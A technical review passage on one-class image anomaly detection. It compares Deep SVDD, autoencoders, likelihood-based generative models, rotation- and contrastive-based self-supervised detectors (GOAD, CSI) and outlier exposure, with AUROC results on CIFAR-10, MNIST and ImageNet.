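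The kernel's width determines what counts as "far", and it is hard to choose without outliers. Tax and Duin, who introduced SVDD, proposed tuning the width on artificial outliers scattered evenly through a sphere around the data. Khan and Madden report that Tax and Duin's experiments suggested this is feasible in up to 30 dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. SVDD also requires a lot of computation because it compares every pair of training examples, which produces a table of 25 million similarities for 5,000 images.

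### Deep SVDD and its collapse

Deep SVDD replaces the kernel's mapping with a neural network $\phi(x;W)$, whose weights W it learns from the normal class. The simpler and slightly better of its two versions has no radius. It minimizes the mean squared distance from a fixed centre, plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{W}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i;W)-c\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|W^{\ell}\|^2.$$

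The anomaly score of a new input $x$ is the squared distance $\|\phi(x;W)-c\|^2$ between its representation and the center $c$. Ruff and colleagues reasoned that to map 5,000 different horse images close to one point, the network has to extract the features that horses share. Truck images lack those features, so they should land farther away.

But the network can also reduce the distance term to 0, its minimum, by outputting c for every image. Every test image then gets the same score, and the AUROC is 50%. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse, and they proved that several ordinary design choices make it possible.

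Learning the centre along with the weights is one choice that allows a trivial solution, because setting all the weights to zero gives every image the same output and the centre can move to that output. The centre therefore has to stay fixed during training, at a point other than the all-zero network's output. Ruff and colleagues set it to the network's average output on the training data, computed before training began.

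The network also can't have bias terms, the constants that most networks add in each layer. If the weights of one layer are zero, a bias still gives that layer a constant output, which later layers can turn into c. Bounded activation functions cause a similar problem. The sigmoid, for example, never exceeds 1. If some feature is positive in every image, a large enough weight on it makes the sigmoid's output almost exactly 1 every time, which then works like a bias. Ruff and colleagues recommend functions such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and has no upper limit.

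These rules block the known routes to collapse, but others may exist. Another drawback, which *DASVDD* (2021) points out, is that a centre chosen in advance may be a poor one. *DASVDD* adds an autoencoder's reconstruction error to the loss so that training can adjust the centre without causing collapse, since a constant output cannot reconstruct different images. The two parts of the loss are then difficult to balance, and a bad balance lets one dominate. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse among Deep SVDD's defects, along with its rough estimates of the centre and radius.

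### How a detector can do worse than chance

In a 2019 comparison on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues reported an average of 58.8% for the one-class support vector machine on raw pixels and 64.8% for Deep SVDD. Ruff and colleagues' own results don't support reading this difference as a clear gain from deep learning. Their support vector machine, run on contrast-normalized images, also averages 64.8% over the ten classes, and a kernel density estimate averages 64.9%.

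| Normal class | Support vector machine, raw pixels | Support vector machine, normalized images | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 40.9% | 63.8% | 65.9% |
| Truck | 48.5% | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| Deer | 75.2% | 66.0% | 60.9% |
| Bird | 65.3% | 50.0% | 50.8% |
| Average of all ten | 58.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |

Tuning complicates the comparison. Ruff and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the support vector machine on test images gave it a small advantage. But the kernel density estimate, which they tuned without test images, did just as well. Hu and colleagues point out that the Deep SVDD paper also reported the best test result over a range of settings.

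Differences in contrast probably explain why the 40.9% for automobiles is below chance. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and both cars and deer vary around the same average grey, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for cars and 0.1 for deer. If all 3,072 values vary independently, the squared distance between two cars averages 3,072 × (0.3² + 0.3²), or about 553. Between a deer and a car it averages 3,072 × (0.1² + 0.3²), or about 307. The deer is closer to the training cars than a new car is, so a detector based on pixel distance gives the deer the lower anomaly score. The bell-curve example showed the same problem in one dimension, where distance from 0 failed to detect the narrow cluster.

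The same effect helps when deer are the normal class, because two deer are only about 61 apart and cars stand out. Real pixels are not independent, but the results in the table fit this account. Normalizing the contrast raised the scores for automobiles by 23 points and trucks by 27, but lowered those for birds by 15 and deer by 9. Tuning on test images can hardly explain the losses. With raw pixels, the detector was probably measuring contrast as much as content, which raised the scores for some classes and lowered them for others.

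Even on normalized images, the simple methods beat Deep SVDD on trucks, deer and frogs. Ruff and colleagues looked at the images that the density estimate rated most normal and found strong overall layouts. Truck photographs mostly divide into street and sky, and the deer and frog photographs have similar colours throughout. Deep SVDD's network uses small local filters, which may be a poor fit for such classes.

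### Autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of an encoder g, which compresses an input into a shorter code, and a decoder h, which rebuilds the input from the code. Training minimizes the reconstruction error on normal data, and the same error later serves as the anomaly score:

$$s(x)=\frac1D\,\|x-h(g(x))\|^2,$$

where D is the number of values in the input. A network that has learned to compress horses should have no good way to encode a truck, and the rebuilt truck should look wrong. Everything depends on the amount of compression. With none, the network can copy any input. With a code that carries no information, the best it can do is output the average horse every time. Ruff and colleagues' autoencoder averaged 89.7% on MNIST but only 59.4% on CIFAR-10.

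Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, explain why autoencoders often reconstruct outliers accurately. Suppose the normal data lie on a diagonal line, such as (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). The autoencoder can encode each point as one number, its position along the line. It reconstructs (2,1), which is off the line, as (1.5,1.5), with a mean squared error of 0.25, so the detector flags it. But it reconstructs (1000,1000) perfectly because that point is on the line, so the detector misses it even though it is far from all the training data.

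Bouman and Heskes prove this in general for linear autoencoders. A code of d numbers spans a d-dimensional flat surface, and any point on that surface has zero reconstruction error, however far it is from the normal data. They show that a simple autoencoder with ReLUs fails in the same way on the diagonal data. In experiments with nonlinear networks, they also observed good reconstructions in the gaps between clusters of normal data.

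Other researchers have proposed different explanations. Some suggest that the network learns to copy its input, though a short enough code appears to prevent that. Others point to simple features, such as edges, that normal images and outliers share, or to weaker network activity on outliers. One remedy is to store typical codes for normal data in a memory and rebuild every input from those. According to Bouman and Heskes, this can limit the problem, but it also makes the network much worse at rebuilding normal data.

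### A 2026 study of success and failure

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, September 2026) gives a geometric account of failures in both directions. It treats the normal data as several components, each lying close to a flat surface. For example, if two lines cross at the origin, their union is the two lines themselves, their join is the whole plane they span, and their meet is what they share, which is only the crossing point.

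An ideal autoencoder could output every point in the union and no others. A linear autoencoder that can rebuild both lines can also rebuild every sum of their points, and therefore the whole plane, which is the join of the two lines. Outliers in that plane then have a reconstruction error of zero. Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness, and if all the outliers lie in the join, the AUROC is exactly 50%. An autoencoder with too little capacity tends to keep the directions that the components share and discard what is specific to each, so it rebuilds normal data badly too. In a small synthetic test, a linear autoencoder that had learned the join scored 45.6%, one with too short a code scored 42.2%, and a nonlinear one that approximated the union scored 100%.

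In the theory, an input's reconstruction error equals its distance from the nearest output the network can produce. Yamaç and colleagues concede that this is not necessarily true of ordinary autoencoders.

Training on reconstruction alone gives the network no reason to avoid the rest of the join. The study therefore adds a loss built from damaged copies of normal inputs. Let s be a normal image, s̃ a damaged copy, ŝ the network's output for that copy, and d a distance. The additional loss is

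$$d(\hat s,s)+\max\{0,\ \alpha\,d(\tilde s,s)-d(\hat s,\tilde s)\}.$$

The first term pulls the output towards the clean image. The second pushes it away from the damaged one, by a margin that grows with the damage. For CIFAR-10, the damage is done by moving patches around, shuffling quarters of the image, swapping colour channels or scrambling its frequencies. In a second stage, the researchers freeze the trained autoencoder and train another one on its codes in the same way. The damaged images are a guess at what outliers look like, and the guarantees cover only the kinds of damage sampled during training.

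The benchmark runs used ten random seeds for each normal class and trained on normal images only. However, the researchers checked each model every 20 training steps and kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set of normal images and outliers, so labelled outliers affected the choice of model but not its training. The comparison between the versions below is fair because they all shared this protocol.

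| Dataset | Plain autoencoder | With the pull term | With pull and push | With the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.74% | 98.54% | 99.38% | 99.35% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.60% | 93.75% | 94.83% | 94.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.96% | 69.32% | 71.30% | 71.73% |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 65.42% | 66.78% | 68.56% | 68.87% |

On digits, most of the improvement came from an old technique, training the network to repair damaged images. On photographs, pushing the output away from the damage helped more. The best version's CIFAR-10 scores ranged from 60.0% for birds to 83.3% for ships. Its lead over Deep SVDD's 64.8% is hard to interpret because even the plain autoencoder beats Deep SVDD by four points. Model selection may account for some of that four-point gap.

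A separate experiment used 4, 5 and 7 together as the normal digits. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the full model's image error detected 12% of the 1s and 88% of the 8s. Yamaç and colleagues interpret the 1 as lying in the join of the three normal digits. Changes to the code in the second stage detected 58% of the 1s, but 87% of the 9s were missed by both measures.

The study also documents one way reconstruction can score below chance. A variational autoencoder (VAE), whose codes have to follow a simple probability distribution, tends to lose fine detail. After training on sharp photographs, it reconstructed strongly blurred ones with about a ninth of the squared error it made on sharp ones. Using that error to detect blur gave an average AUROC of 13.3%. A plain autoencoder reconstructed both kinds almost perfectly and scored 56.8%. A similar effect may explain the VAE's results on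 CIFAR-10, where it scored 38.6% with either automobiles or trucks as the normal class, but 74.8% with deer.

### Likelihood as an anomaly score

Generative models learn the distribution of their training data, and some can compute a density p(x) for any input, exactly or approximately. The natural anomaly score is then −log p(x). This score requires no sphere or code length, and researchers long regarded it as a principled way to recognize unfamiliar inputs.

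In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, an invertible network that maps images to Gaussian noise and can compute their exact densities, on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. They then tested it on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from Google Street View. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so lower means more likely. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, that is a difference of about 3,300 bits, so the model assigned a typical house number about 2^3300 times the likelihood of a typical new CIFAR-10 image.

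The same thing happened with a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, which gave its own test images 2.958 bits and handwritten digits 1.833. VAEs and PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, also showed the effect. Stopping training early did not help. The effect was not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the term in Glow's density formula that accounts for stretching and squeezing, because it favoured the house numbers. But the effect remained when they rebuilt the network to make this term the same for every image. For networks of that kind, they traced the difference in likelihood to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model. Something similar happened with the deer and the cars, where images with less variation around a similar average were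 scored as more normal than the normal class.

Later researchers mostly kept the models and changed the score. Smooth images have high densities under almost any model, so one proposal corrects for an image's complexity by subtracting the length of its compressed file from −log p(x). In effect, the compressor supplies a density for images in general, which replaces the unknown density of outliers in the ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$. Another score, likelihood regret, measures how much a VAE's likelihood for an image rises when the encoder is tuned to that image alone. Le Lan and Dinh's re-encoding argument is broader because it applies even to a perfect density.

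The choice of test data may also be a problem. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) argues that a distribution mismatch makes the house numbers a misleading benchmark. This mismatch cannot fully explain the reversal, because the same reversal occurred with the digits and clothes, where no house numbers were used.

### Digits and photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues compared whole datasets, but one-class results exist for older density methods. The table shows these results beside those of the other families, averaged over ten classes.

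| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimate | 86.9% | 64.9% |
| Convolutional autoencoder (2018) | 89.7% | 59.4% |
| One-class support vector machine, normalized images | 91.3% | 64.8% |
| Deep SVDD | 94.8% | 64.8% |
| VAE | 97.0% | 58.3% |
| OCGAN | 97.5% | 65.6% |

A detector's rank on digits is a poor predictor of its rank on photographs. The VAE is near the top on MNIST and last on CIFAR-10, and the kernel density estimate is last on MNIST but second on CIFAR-10. A probable reason is that MNIST digits are centred white strokes of similar size on a black background, so most of the variation in their pixels comes from the shape of the digit. In photographs of cars, the pixels vary mainly with the paint, background, light and angle. A method that encloses, reconstructs or models pixels has to account for this variation, even though it is irrelevant to whether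 the object is a car.

The gap had not closed by 2026. Yamaç and colleagues' best detector puts fewer than 1% of pairs in the wrong order on MNIST, but 28% on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that reconstruction error is still a weaker score than some alternatives for many of the CIFAR-100 superclasses. Their average on CIFAR-100 is 68.9%, almost ten points below that of a 2018 detector trained to recognize geometric transformations.

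## Experiments with detectors trained on artificial labels

A classifier needs at least two classes to distinguish, so self-supervised methods create labels from the data themselves. For example, rotating each of the 5,000 training images of cars in CIFAR-10 by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives 20,000 images in four classes, one for each angle. An ordinary classifier can then learn to predict the angle. It is trained only on cars, and its task has nothing to do with outliers. Using it as a detector assumes that it will predict the angle with less confidence when the image shows a cat.

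### The scoring rule and what it assumes

At test time, the detector turns an image x by each angle r, which gives $R_r(x)$, and reads off the probability that the network assigns to the correct angle. The anomaly score is the negative of the average:

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} p\big(r \mid R_r(x)\big).$$

Suppose the four probabilities for a new car are 0.99, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.95, and those for a cat are 0.80, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.35. The averages are 0.97 and 0.50, so the cat gets the higher anomaly score (−0.50 against −0.97). Only the probability of the correct angle is counted, so a confident wrong answer raises the anomaly score just as an uncertain answer does. With this rule and rotations alone, Hendrycks and colleagues averaged 83.3% on CIFAR-10 in 2019, against 64.8% for Deep SVDD.

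It is not obvious why this should work, and an ideal classifier would often fail at it. Turning an image only moves its pixels around, so the density of cars turned by r, at some image y, is the density of upright cars at y turned back again. An ideal classifier divides this density by the sum for all four angles. All four terms of the average then come out the same, and the score is

$$s^*(x) = -\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{\sum_{r} p_{\text{in}}(R_r(x))}.$$

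Rotation prediction compares an image with rotated copies of itself. An upright cat is extremely unlikely under the density of cars, but if a cat on its side is even less likely, the ideal classifier is certain that the cat is upright and rates it as normal. The method therefore depends on how a real network differs from the ideal one. The network has to judge the angle by features that cats lack, such as wheels and windscreens, rather than by cues that most photographs share, such as light from above.

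Training does not guarantee this. In *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, Bergman and Hoshen (2020) point out that if outliers lie entirely outside the normal region, all the densities in the fraction are zero and the network's output there is arbitrary. They therefore expect the scores of outliers to vary widely.

The normal class must also have a usual orientation. If its images look the same at every angle, the four densities are equal and every normal image scores −1/4. An outlier with a clear top and bottom can then score as more normal than the normal images.

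### Seventy-two transformations

*Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (Golan and El-Yaniv, 2018) presented the first detector of this kind to do well on one-class splits of photographs. Its classes combine the four rotations with an optional mirror flip and optional shifts of a quarter of the image's width, height or both. Two flip options, nine shift options and four rotations make 72 classes, so 5,000 photographs become 360,000 labelled images.

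The first version of their paper used the plain average of the correct probabilities and reached 85.2% on CIFAR-10. It also included an experiment on larger photographs of cats and dogs, where the detector trains on one animal and must flag the other. Five competing methods averaged between 47.7% and 52.5%, about what guessing would achieve, even though Golan and El-Yaniv had tuned two of them on the test results. Their own detector averaged 87.9%.

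The final version of the method replaces the plain average. For each transformation, it fits a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities, to the network's outputs on the training images. A new image then counts as normal to the extent that its outputs resemble theirs:

$$n(x)=\sum_{i}(\tilde\alpha_i-1)\cdot\log y(T_i(x)),$$

where $y(T_i(x))$ is the list of 72 probabilities for the image under transformation i, and $\tilde\alpha_i$ holds the fitted parameters. This takes account of the confusions that are usual for the normal class. Mirror flips probably cause many of them. A car facing left becomes, when flipped, an ordinary car facing right, so the network should split its probability between two answers even for a normal car. The plain average penalizes this split, while the fitted distribution accepts it if the training cars show it too.

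The final version reports 86.0% on CIFAR-10, 78.7% on the CIFAR-100 superclasses and 93.5% on Fashion-MNIST. Earlier detectors had already done well on Fashion-MNIST, so the progress was mainly on the CIFAR photographs.

### Two figures for one method

Hendrycks and colleagues list this method at 82.3% on CIFAR-10, almost four points below the published result, and do not explain the difference. The Dirichlet step is the likely reason, since Bergman and Hoshen got 81.6% without it. They had checked their setup on Fashion-MNIST, where the original code with the step reproduced the published numbers.

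| Normal class | Listed by Hendrycks and colleagues | Rerun without the Dirichlet step | Golan and El-Yaniv, first version | Golan and El-Yaniv, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 82.0% | 78.4% | 83.1% | 83.4% |
| Horse | 88.7% | 89.3% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Ship | 89.5% | 88.6% | 90.7% | 93.3% |
| Truck | 83.4% | 82.4% | 87.6% | 91.3% |
| Average of all ten | 82.3% | 81.6% | 85.2% | 86.0% |

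For horses, ships and trucks, the listed figures are within about a point of the rerun and well below the final version. The match is weaker for frogs. The missing step can't be the whole explanation, because Golan and El-Yaniv's first version also lacked it and still reached 85.2%. Some detail of the training must matter too. The choice of figure also affects how large the next improvement looks, since Hendrycks and colleagues' own detector is 7.8 points ahead of the method as they listed it but only 4.1 ahead of the method as published.

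### Three smaller questions instead of one large one

Hendrycks and colleagues split the task among three outputs, called heads, which share all the earlier layers of the network. One head predicts the rotation, another the vertical shift (up 8 pixels, down 8 pixels or none), and the third the horizontal shift. Each training image undergoes one of 36 combinations of these changes, but the heads have only four, three and three possible answers, respectively. The network no longer has to predict mirror flips, which are ambiguous for cars because cars can face left or right. Flipped images are instead included in the training data as ordinary variety.

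| Normal class | Rotation only | Rotation and shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 71.9% | 77.5% |
| Automobile | 94.5% | 96.9% |
| Bird | 78.4% | 87.3% |
| Cat | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| Deer | 77.2% | 92.7% |
| Dog | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Frog | 81.6% | 90.9% |
| Horse | 93.7% | 96.5% |
| Ship | 90.7% | 95.2% |
| Truck | 88.8% | 93.3% |
| Average | 83.3% | 90.1% |

Automobiles are now the easiest class, although the one-class support vector machine did worst on them when it used raw pixels. Airplanes are the hardest, perhaps because a plane against an empty sky gives few clues to which way is up. The shifts helped most with deer, cats, frogs and birds. The average of 90.1% was also higher than that of a detector that Hendrycks and colleagues trained with outside photographs as stand-in outliers.

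Not every self-supervised task produces a good detector. In the same comparison, Deep InfoMax, which trains a network to keep as much information about its input as possible, averaged 57.9%. Invariant Information Clustering, which trains a network to group images while ignoring rotation, scaling and skewing, reached 67.4%. Learning to notice rotation was evidently more useful here than learning to ignore it.

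On the 30 ImageNet classes, Hendrycks and colleagues added components one at a time:

| Detector | Average over 30 classes |
|---|---|
| Rotation | 65.3% |
| Rotation and shifts | 77.9% |
| Rotation, with self-attention | 81.6% |
| Rotation and shifts, with self-attention | 84.8% |
| The same, also predicting whether the image was resized | 85.7% |

Self-attention, which lets a network compare distant parts of an image, helped more than the shifts did. This fits the idea that a network must take in the whole shape to judge its angle, since the stripes on a small patch of zebra look much the same upright or upside down.

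Some of these gains depend on the network as much as on the task. On ImageNet, replacing the standard network with a Wide RevNet raised the rotation-only detector from 65.3% to 77.5%, about as much as adding shifts had. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect on CIFAR-10 when they reran the detectors with another network. Rotation alone rose from 83.3% to 88.4%, while rotation with shifts stayed close to its old figure, at 89.8%, so the shifts added 1.4 points instead of 6.8.

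The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted Hendrycks and colleagues' paper in 2019, but the reviewers' main concern was that the findings lacked a theoretical justification. Golan and El-Yaniv had also left such a theory to future work.

### Distances instead of confidence

Bergman and Hoshen tried to repair the arbitrary answers on outliers. Their detector, GOAD, maps each transformed image to a feature vector f and computes a centre $c_m$ for each transformation m, which is the average of the training images' features under that transformation. Training pulls features towards the right centre and away from the others. The probability of a transformation then depends on distance:

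$$\tilde p(m\mid T_m(x))=\frac{e^{-\|f(T_m(x))-c_m\|^2}+\varepsilon}{\sum_{m'}e^{-\|f(T_m(x))-c_{m'}\|^2}+M\varepsilon},$$

where M is the number of transformations and ε is a small constant. The anomaly score adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities.

The constant ε matters for images far from all the centres. Without it, if an image's squared distances to two centres are 100 and 105, the nearer centre gets a probability of 99.3%, although the image resembles neither group. With ε at one millionth, both exponentials are negligible beside it, and each centre gets a probability of about 50%. The detector therefore has to place an image near the right centre to be confident, much as Deep SVDD requires an image to be near its single centre.

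GOAD averaged 88.2% on CIFAR-10 with Golan and El-Yaniv's transformations, against 81.6% for their method without the Dirichlet step. When Tack and colleagues reran GOAD with a different network, it lost this advantage, scoring 85.1%, three points below plain rotation prediction. Its more lasting contribution may be to data other than images. A row in a table of medical measurements has no orientation, so Bergman and Hoshen multiplied each row by random matrices and trained the network to recognize which matrix they had used. They found that this did not work well on photographs, because random matrices destroy the arrangement of neighbouring pixels that image networks rely on.

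### Contrastive learning and CSI

Transformation prediction asks how an image has changed. Contrastive learning asks which altered images come from the same original. SimCLR, the version that most of these detectors build on, makes two copies of every image in a batch through random cropping, mirroring, colour changes and conversion to grey. The network turns each copy into a feature vector z. For every copy, the loss is

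$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}+\sum_{z^-}e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^-)/\tau}},$$

where $z^+$ is the vector of the other copy of the same image (the positive) and the $z^-$ are the vectors of all other copies in the batch (the negatives). The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar negatives. Training brings the two copies of one car together and pushes different cars apart.

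Tack and colleagues turned this into a detector by multiplying the length of an image's feature vector by the image's similarity to the nearest training image. Normal images tend to have longer vectors, probably because only they are used in training, and each training step slightly lengthens their vectors. The loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, so each step moves a vector at right angles to its current direction, making it a little longer. This simple detector already averaged 87.9% on CIFAR-10, higher than Golan and El-Yaniv's 86.0%.

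CSI, short for "contrasting shifted instances", adds strongly altered copies of images as negatives. Each car enters the batch at all four angles, and the network has to treat a car on its side as a different image from the upright one. An extra head predicts the angle. At test time, the detector turns the new image to each angle, compares it with training images at the same angle, adds the output of the angle head, and averages the results over many random crops and colour changes.

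The full method averaged 94.3% on CIFAR-10, a record in 2020 for detectors trained without outside images. Its scores ranged from 86.4% for cats to 99.1% for automobiles, and the score for airplanes rose to 89.9%. The improvement was larger on varied classes, with scores rising from 79.8% to 89.6% on the CIFAR-100 superclasses and from 85.7% to 91.6% on the 30 ImageNet classes.

Both additions contributed. Using rotated copies as negatives without the angle head gave 91.6%, and using the angle head alone gave 88.6%. The elaborate scoring also helped, since the fully trained network reached only 91.3% when it scored each image once with the simple rule.

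Tack and colleagues also tried other alterations in place of rotation. They first used the altered images as positives, which teaches the network to ignore the alteration, and then as negatives. The first column of numbers shows how well plain SimCLR, trained on normal images, could tell altered normal images from unaltered ones.

| Alteration | How detectable it is | CIFAR-10 score as a positive | CIFAR-10 score as a negative |
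|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2% | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Shuffling parts of the image | 83.8% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Blanking out a square | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Random noise | 74.4% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Keeping only the edges | 69.2% | 85.0% | 88.3% |

Without any of these alterations, the score was 87.9%. Every alteration raised the score at least slightly when used as a negative, and all but blur lowered it when used as a positive. Rotation had the largest effect, raising the score by 6.4 points when the network was trained to distinguish rotated images from the originals and lowering it by 11.4 when the network was trained to treat them as the same. SimCLR and CSI did about equally well at ordinary classification. A simple classifier built on the features of a network trained on all ten classes was about 90% accurate with either method, so features that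 are equally good for classification can differ in their value for detection.

### Why ordinary contrastive features suit one class badly

In *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) explain the benefit of rotated copies differently, starting from a conflict between contrastive learning and one-class detection. Deep SVDD's objective pulls all normal images together, while the contrastive loss pushes any two different images apart, even when both are cars.

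As the number of negatives in contrastive learning grows, the ideal solution spreads the training images evenly over the surface of a sphere. This suits later classification, where the network must distinguish many kinds of objects. With one normal class, however, it leaves no empty region for outliers, so if that class is cars, a truck will always land close to some car. Deep SVDD has the opposite defect, since it risks mapping every image to one point.

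The experiments support this account. With large batches, which supply many negatives, the network's final outputs were nearly uniform and detected outliers barely better than chance. The network did not learn useful features with batches of fewer than 16 images either. A batch of 32 worked best, although contrastive learning usually uses hundreds or thousands. Features from an earlier layer also detected outliers much better than the final outputs did. Sohn and colleagues therefore add a few layers, called a projection head, for training and discard them afterwards.

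Sohn and colleagues' main remedy is to include rotated copies as separate images, as CSI does. They explain that the rotated cars take up part of the sphere, so the upright cars have to fit into a smaller region and leave space elsewhere. Tack and colleagues instead regard the rotated copies as artificial outliers. An experiment with mirror flips supports Sohn and colleagues' view, at least in part. Using mirrored copies as separate images raised the CIFAR-10 score from 89.0% to 90.7%, even though a mirrored horse is still a normal horse.

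The method first trains a network to learn features by self-supervision, then applies a classical detector, either a one-class support vector machine or a kernel density estimate, to those features instead of to pixels. Separating these stages made it possible to test whether the old scoring rule wasted information. All rows of the table except the first use the kernel density estimate. The last column comes from a separate test on photographs of faces, with those without eyeglasses as the normal class and those with eyeglasses as outliers.

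| Features | Score | CIFAR-10 | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | Confidence in the angle | 86.8% | 51.4% |
| Rotation prediction | Density of the features | 89.3% | 77.4% |
| Rotation prediction with a projection head | Density of the features | 91.3% | 69.5% |
| Contrastive | Density of the features | 89.0% | 84.6% |
| Contrastive with rotated copies | Density of the features | 92.4% | 85.6% |

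Replacing the confidence score with a density estimate added 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 without retraining the network. On the contrastive features with rotated copies, the support vector machine scored 92.5%, marginally better than the density estimate. Sohn and colleagues use this figure in their comparison with earlier work. It is below CSI's 94.3%, but CSI averages over many altered copies of each test image, while the two-stage method evaluates each image once. Adding mirrored copies to the rotated ones closed most of the gap, bringing the two-stage method to 93.7%.

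Kernel density estimation on pixels had scored 64.9% on the same task. The main obstacle on photographs was therefore the lack of features in which distance reflects content, rather than the classical detectors from previous decades.

### What each transformation takes for granted

In three experiments with handwritten digits and the same kind of network, Golan and El-Yaniv showed that the method works poorly when the transformation doesn't visibly change the normal class. They first trained a network to tell 8s from their mirror images, then used it to detect 3s. An 8 is nearly symmetric, so its mirror image still looks like an 8 and the network had little to learn. The AUROC was 64.6%. With 3 as the normal digit and 8 as the outlier, the same transformation gave 95.7%. When 8 was the normal digit again but the flip was replaced with a 7-pixel shift, the AUROC was 91.9%.

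Something similar may explain Golan and El-Yaniv's weakest results on CIFAR-100. In the first version of the paper, the detector scored 58.3% with non-insect invertebrates as the normal class and 61.7% with insects, but 91.1% with trees. They attribute the low scores to variety within those classes. Another possible reason is that people often photograph crabs and beetles from above, so the photos have no natural "up", whereas trees nearly always stand upright.

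A transformation that visibly changes images does not help detect outliers if it affects them in the same way as normal images. The eyeglasses test is an extreme case, because a face is equally easy to orient with or without glasses. Confidence in the predicted angle scored 51.4%, about chance. The features did contain some information about glasses, since a density estimate on the same network reached 77.4%, but predicting the rotation did not require that information, so the confidence score did not reflect it. Adding a projection head, which had helped on CIFAR-10, made detection worse here.

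Sohn and colleagues also traced which parts of an image influenced the scores. With dogs as the normal class, the rotation classifier sometimes relied on a human face in the background, which helps to determine the image's orientation but is a poor cue for recognizing a dog. The classifier still reached an AUROC of 86.1% on the cat and dog images, so a detector can score well while relying on the wrong features.

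The best transformation may be different for other data. Tack and colleagues tried CSI on photographs of textures, with images of textiles as outliers. Most textures look the same at any angle, and using rotated copies as negatives made the detector worse than plain SimCLR, while using copies with added noise made it better. The choice of milder alterations, such as random cropping, also matters. When Tack and colleagues removed cropping from plain SimCLR, its CIFAR-10 score fell from 87.9% to 55.7%.

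They propose choosing the transformation that plain SimCLR detects most easily, as long as the altered images remain meaningful. This requires only normal data, and it selects rotation for CIFAR-10 and noise for textures. Below the top choice, the ranking is only a rough guide, since blanking out a square is easier to detect than noise but less useful. The rule also measures only how strange the altered images are, not whether real outliers differ from normal images in the same way. For the eyeglasses test, the rule would presumably select rotation, because a face on its side is plainly strange, but rotated copies improved the contrastive detector there by only one point.

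## Experiments that add outlier images or pretrained features

A network can learn to contrast upright cars with rotated ones, but the outliers in the test set are frogs and ships. Data from outside the normal class can supply a more direct contrast. In outlier exposure, researchers train the detector on unrelated images as stand-ins for outliers. Alternatively, they start from pretrained features, which are the internal descriptions of images from a network that has learned to tell many kinds of objects apart.

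Both approaches add information that the normal class lacks. Steinwart and colleagues showed that a density-based detector is in effect a classifier trained against samples from a reference distribution μ. If μ is uniform, those samples are images of random coloured noise. Outlier exposure replaces the noise with photographs, which have far more in common with images of frogs or ships. Pretrained features leave the distribution of outliers unspecified, but they re-encode the images so that the distance between them depends more on content and less on paint colour and lighting.

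### Outlier exposure

Take the yes/no classifier from the theory section, with an output g(x) that should be high for normal images. Given n normal images $x_i$ and m outside images $x'_j$, training minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1+e^{-g(x_i)}\big)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\big(1+e^{g(x'_j)}\big),$$

and the anomaly score is −g(x). With normal images alone, the network could bring the loss down to 0.007 by giving every image an output of 5. Now the same constant costs another 5.007 on the outside images, so the network has to find features that separate the two groups.

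In their 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues took the outside images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images, after removing the CIFAR images from it. They used a variant of this loss, the focal loss, which concentrates training on hard examples by multiplying each image's loss by a power of (1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. With the usual exponent of 2, an image classified correctly with 90% confidence contributes a hundredth of its ordinary loss. The resulting detector averaged 87.3%, below the 90.1% of their self-supervised detector, which used no outside images.

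They also combined the two. On normal images, the network still had to predict the rotation and shifts. On outside images, it had to give every possible answer the same probability. For the four angles, a loss that does this is

$$-\frac14\sum_{r}\log p(r\mid x'),$$

which is smallest when each probability is 1/4. This addresses a weakness of rotation prediction, whose answers on unfamiliar images are otherwise arbitrary and sometimes confident. Hendrycks and colleagues rotated and shifted the outside images too, so that the alterations themselves would not give them away.

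| Normal class | Outlier exposure | Self-supervision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 87.6% | 77.5% | 90.4% |
| Bird | 78.6% | 87.3% | 93.7% |
| Cat | 79.9% | 80.9% | 88.1% |
| Deer | 81.7% | 92.7% | 97.4% |
| Frog | 93.3% | 90.9% | 97.1% |
| Average of all ten | 87.3% | 90.1% | 95.6% |

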